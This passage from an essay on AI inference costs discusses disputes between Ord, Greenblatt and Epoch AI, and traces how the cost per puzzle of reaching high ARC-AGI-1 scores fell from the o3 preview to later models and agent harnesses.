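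On METR's tasks, the evidence favors Greenblatt. AISI also found that the minimum number of tokens needed to solve a task grows no faster than the time a human needs, which supports the same view. But most of these tasks are software work, and Ord's concern may apply better to tasks such as hard mathematics, where a model can benefit from thinking for much longer than it needs to write the answer.

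### How long high costs last

Epoch AI's reply to Ord concerns how the cost of a task changes over time, not how cost changes with task length. Ord's analysis of agents included only models that were among the best available at their release, so it can't show how quickly later models do the same work more cheaply. If the first agent able to rebuild a complicated website does it for $50,000, a tenfold yearly fall would bring the cost to $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

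Epoch AI expects distillation to have limits. Models below some size probably can't act as capable general agents however well developers distill them, and heavily distilled models seem more brittle. Benchmarks also overstate the abilities of distilled models, so the measured fall in cost may be larger than the fall users see.

Researchers disagree about whether developers could train models more instead of using more inference. From OpenAI's charts for o1, Ord estimated that 100 times as much inference raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. By that estimate, matching the inference gain would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Epoch AI considers this weak evidence because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the axes, and because in one study a better training method more than doubled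 the slope of the curve of performance against training compute.

### What 88% on ARC-AGI-1 has cost

Each puzzle in the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark shows a few grids before and after some transformation, and the solver has to apply the same transformation to a new grid. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that a preview version of o3 scored 75.7% with 6 samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. The larger run used about 172 times as much compute to gain about 12 points, and took 57 million tokens per puzzle. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle to solve them.

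The estimated cost per puzzle of the larger o3 run has changed twice, although the number of tokens and operations stayed the same. Ord's January 2025 essay put it at about $3,000. That spring, ARC Prize recalculated it using o1-pro's price, and BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* gave the new figure as possibly $30,000. In December 2025, ARC Prize switched to o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens, which gives $4,560.

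By June 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 at its lowest effort setting scored 88.0% for $0.67 per puzzle, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. How far the cost per puzzle has fallen since o3 depends on which o3 figure is the baseline.

| o3 run, December 2024 | Cost per puzzle | Fall to $0.67 | Equivalent per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87.5%, first estimate | $3,000 | 4,500-fold | about 330-fold |
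| 87.5%, at o1-pro's price | $30,000 | 45,000-fold | about 1,600-fold |
| 87.5%, at o3-pro's price | $4,560 | 6,800-fold | about 440-fold |
| 75.7%, at o3-pro's price | $26 | 39-fold | about 12-fold |

The rate in the last row is close to the one Gundlach and colleagues found for AIME, and it is a lower bound because Opus 4.8 also scored 12 points higher. The other rows start from a run that gained its last few points by using a thousand samples per puzzle, so a better model could reach the same score with a tiny fraction of the compute.

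Ord had expected the cost to fall about fourfold a year, threefold from algorithms and 1.4-fold from hardware. At that rate, a thousandfold fall would take about five years, and Ord's best guess was that AI would beat o3's score at human-level cost in less than six. It took less than 18 months. Ord was right that o3's result showed little about what was affordable at the time, but an average rate of progress was a poor predictor of how long the most expensive result would stay expensive.

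Some of the fall may not reflect a general improvement. OpenAI had trained the o3 preview on 75% of the public training puzzles. It never sold that version, so ARC Prize had to use another model's price. The Decoder reports that the o3 OpenAI released scored only 41% at low effort. ARC Prize also acknowledges that the private puzzles may leak to some extent over time, because it has to send them through companies' systems. Later models may have seen more puzzles of this kind.

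Outside researchers' systems also became cheaper to run on the benchmark's public puzzles, which are easier. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (Moghe and Chin, 2026) lists a 2024 system that scored 53.6% at about $29 per puzzle and a 2025 system that scored 77.1% at an estimated $2.56. The paper's own system uses the open-weight DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning turned off. The model scored 15.5% with one direct answer per puzzle and 67.25%, at $0.62 per puzzle, with a scaffold that let it look for patterns, write a program and test it on the examples.

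As ARC-AGI-1 became cheap, the foundation's newer tests became the expensive ones. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games, Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% for about $10,000. A few months later, GPT-6 Astra scored roughly 99%, according to MindStudio, and its two runs cost $18,817 and $26,098, according to R&D World. The test set-up may have differed from the Opus run's, but spending two to three times as much can't account for most of a gain that large.
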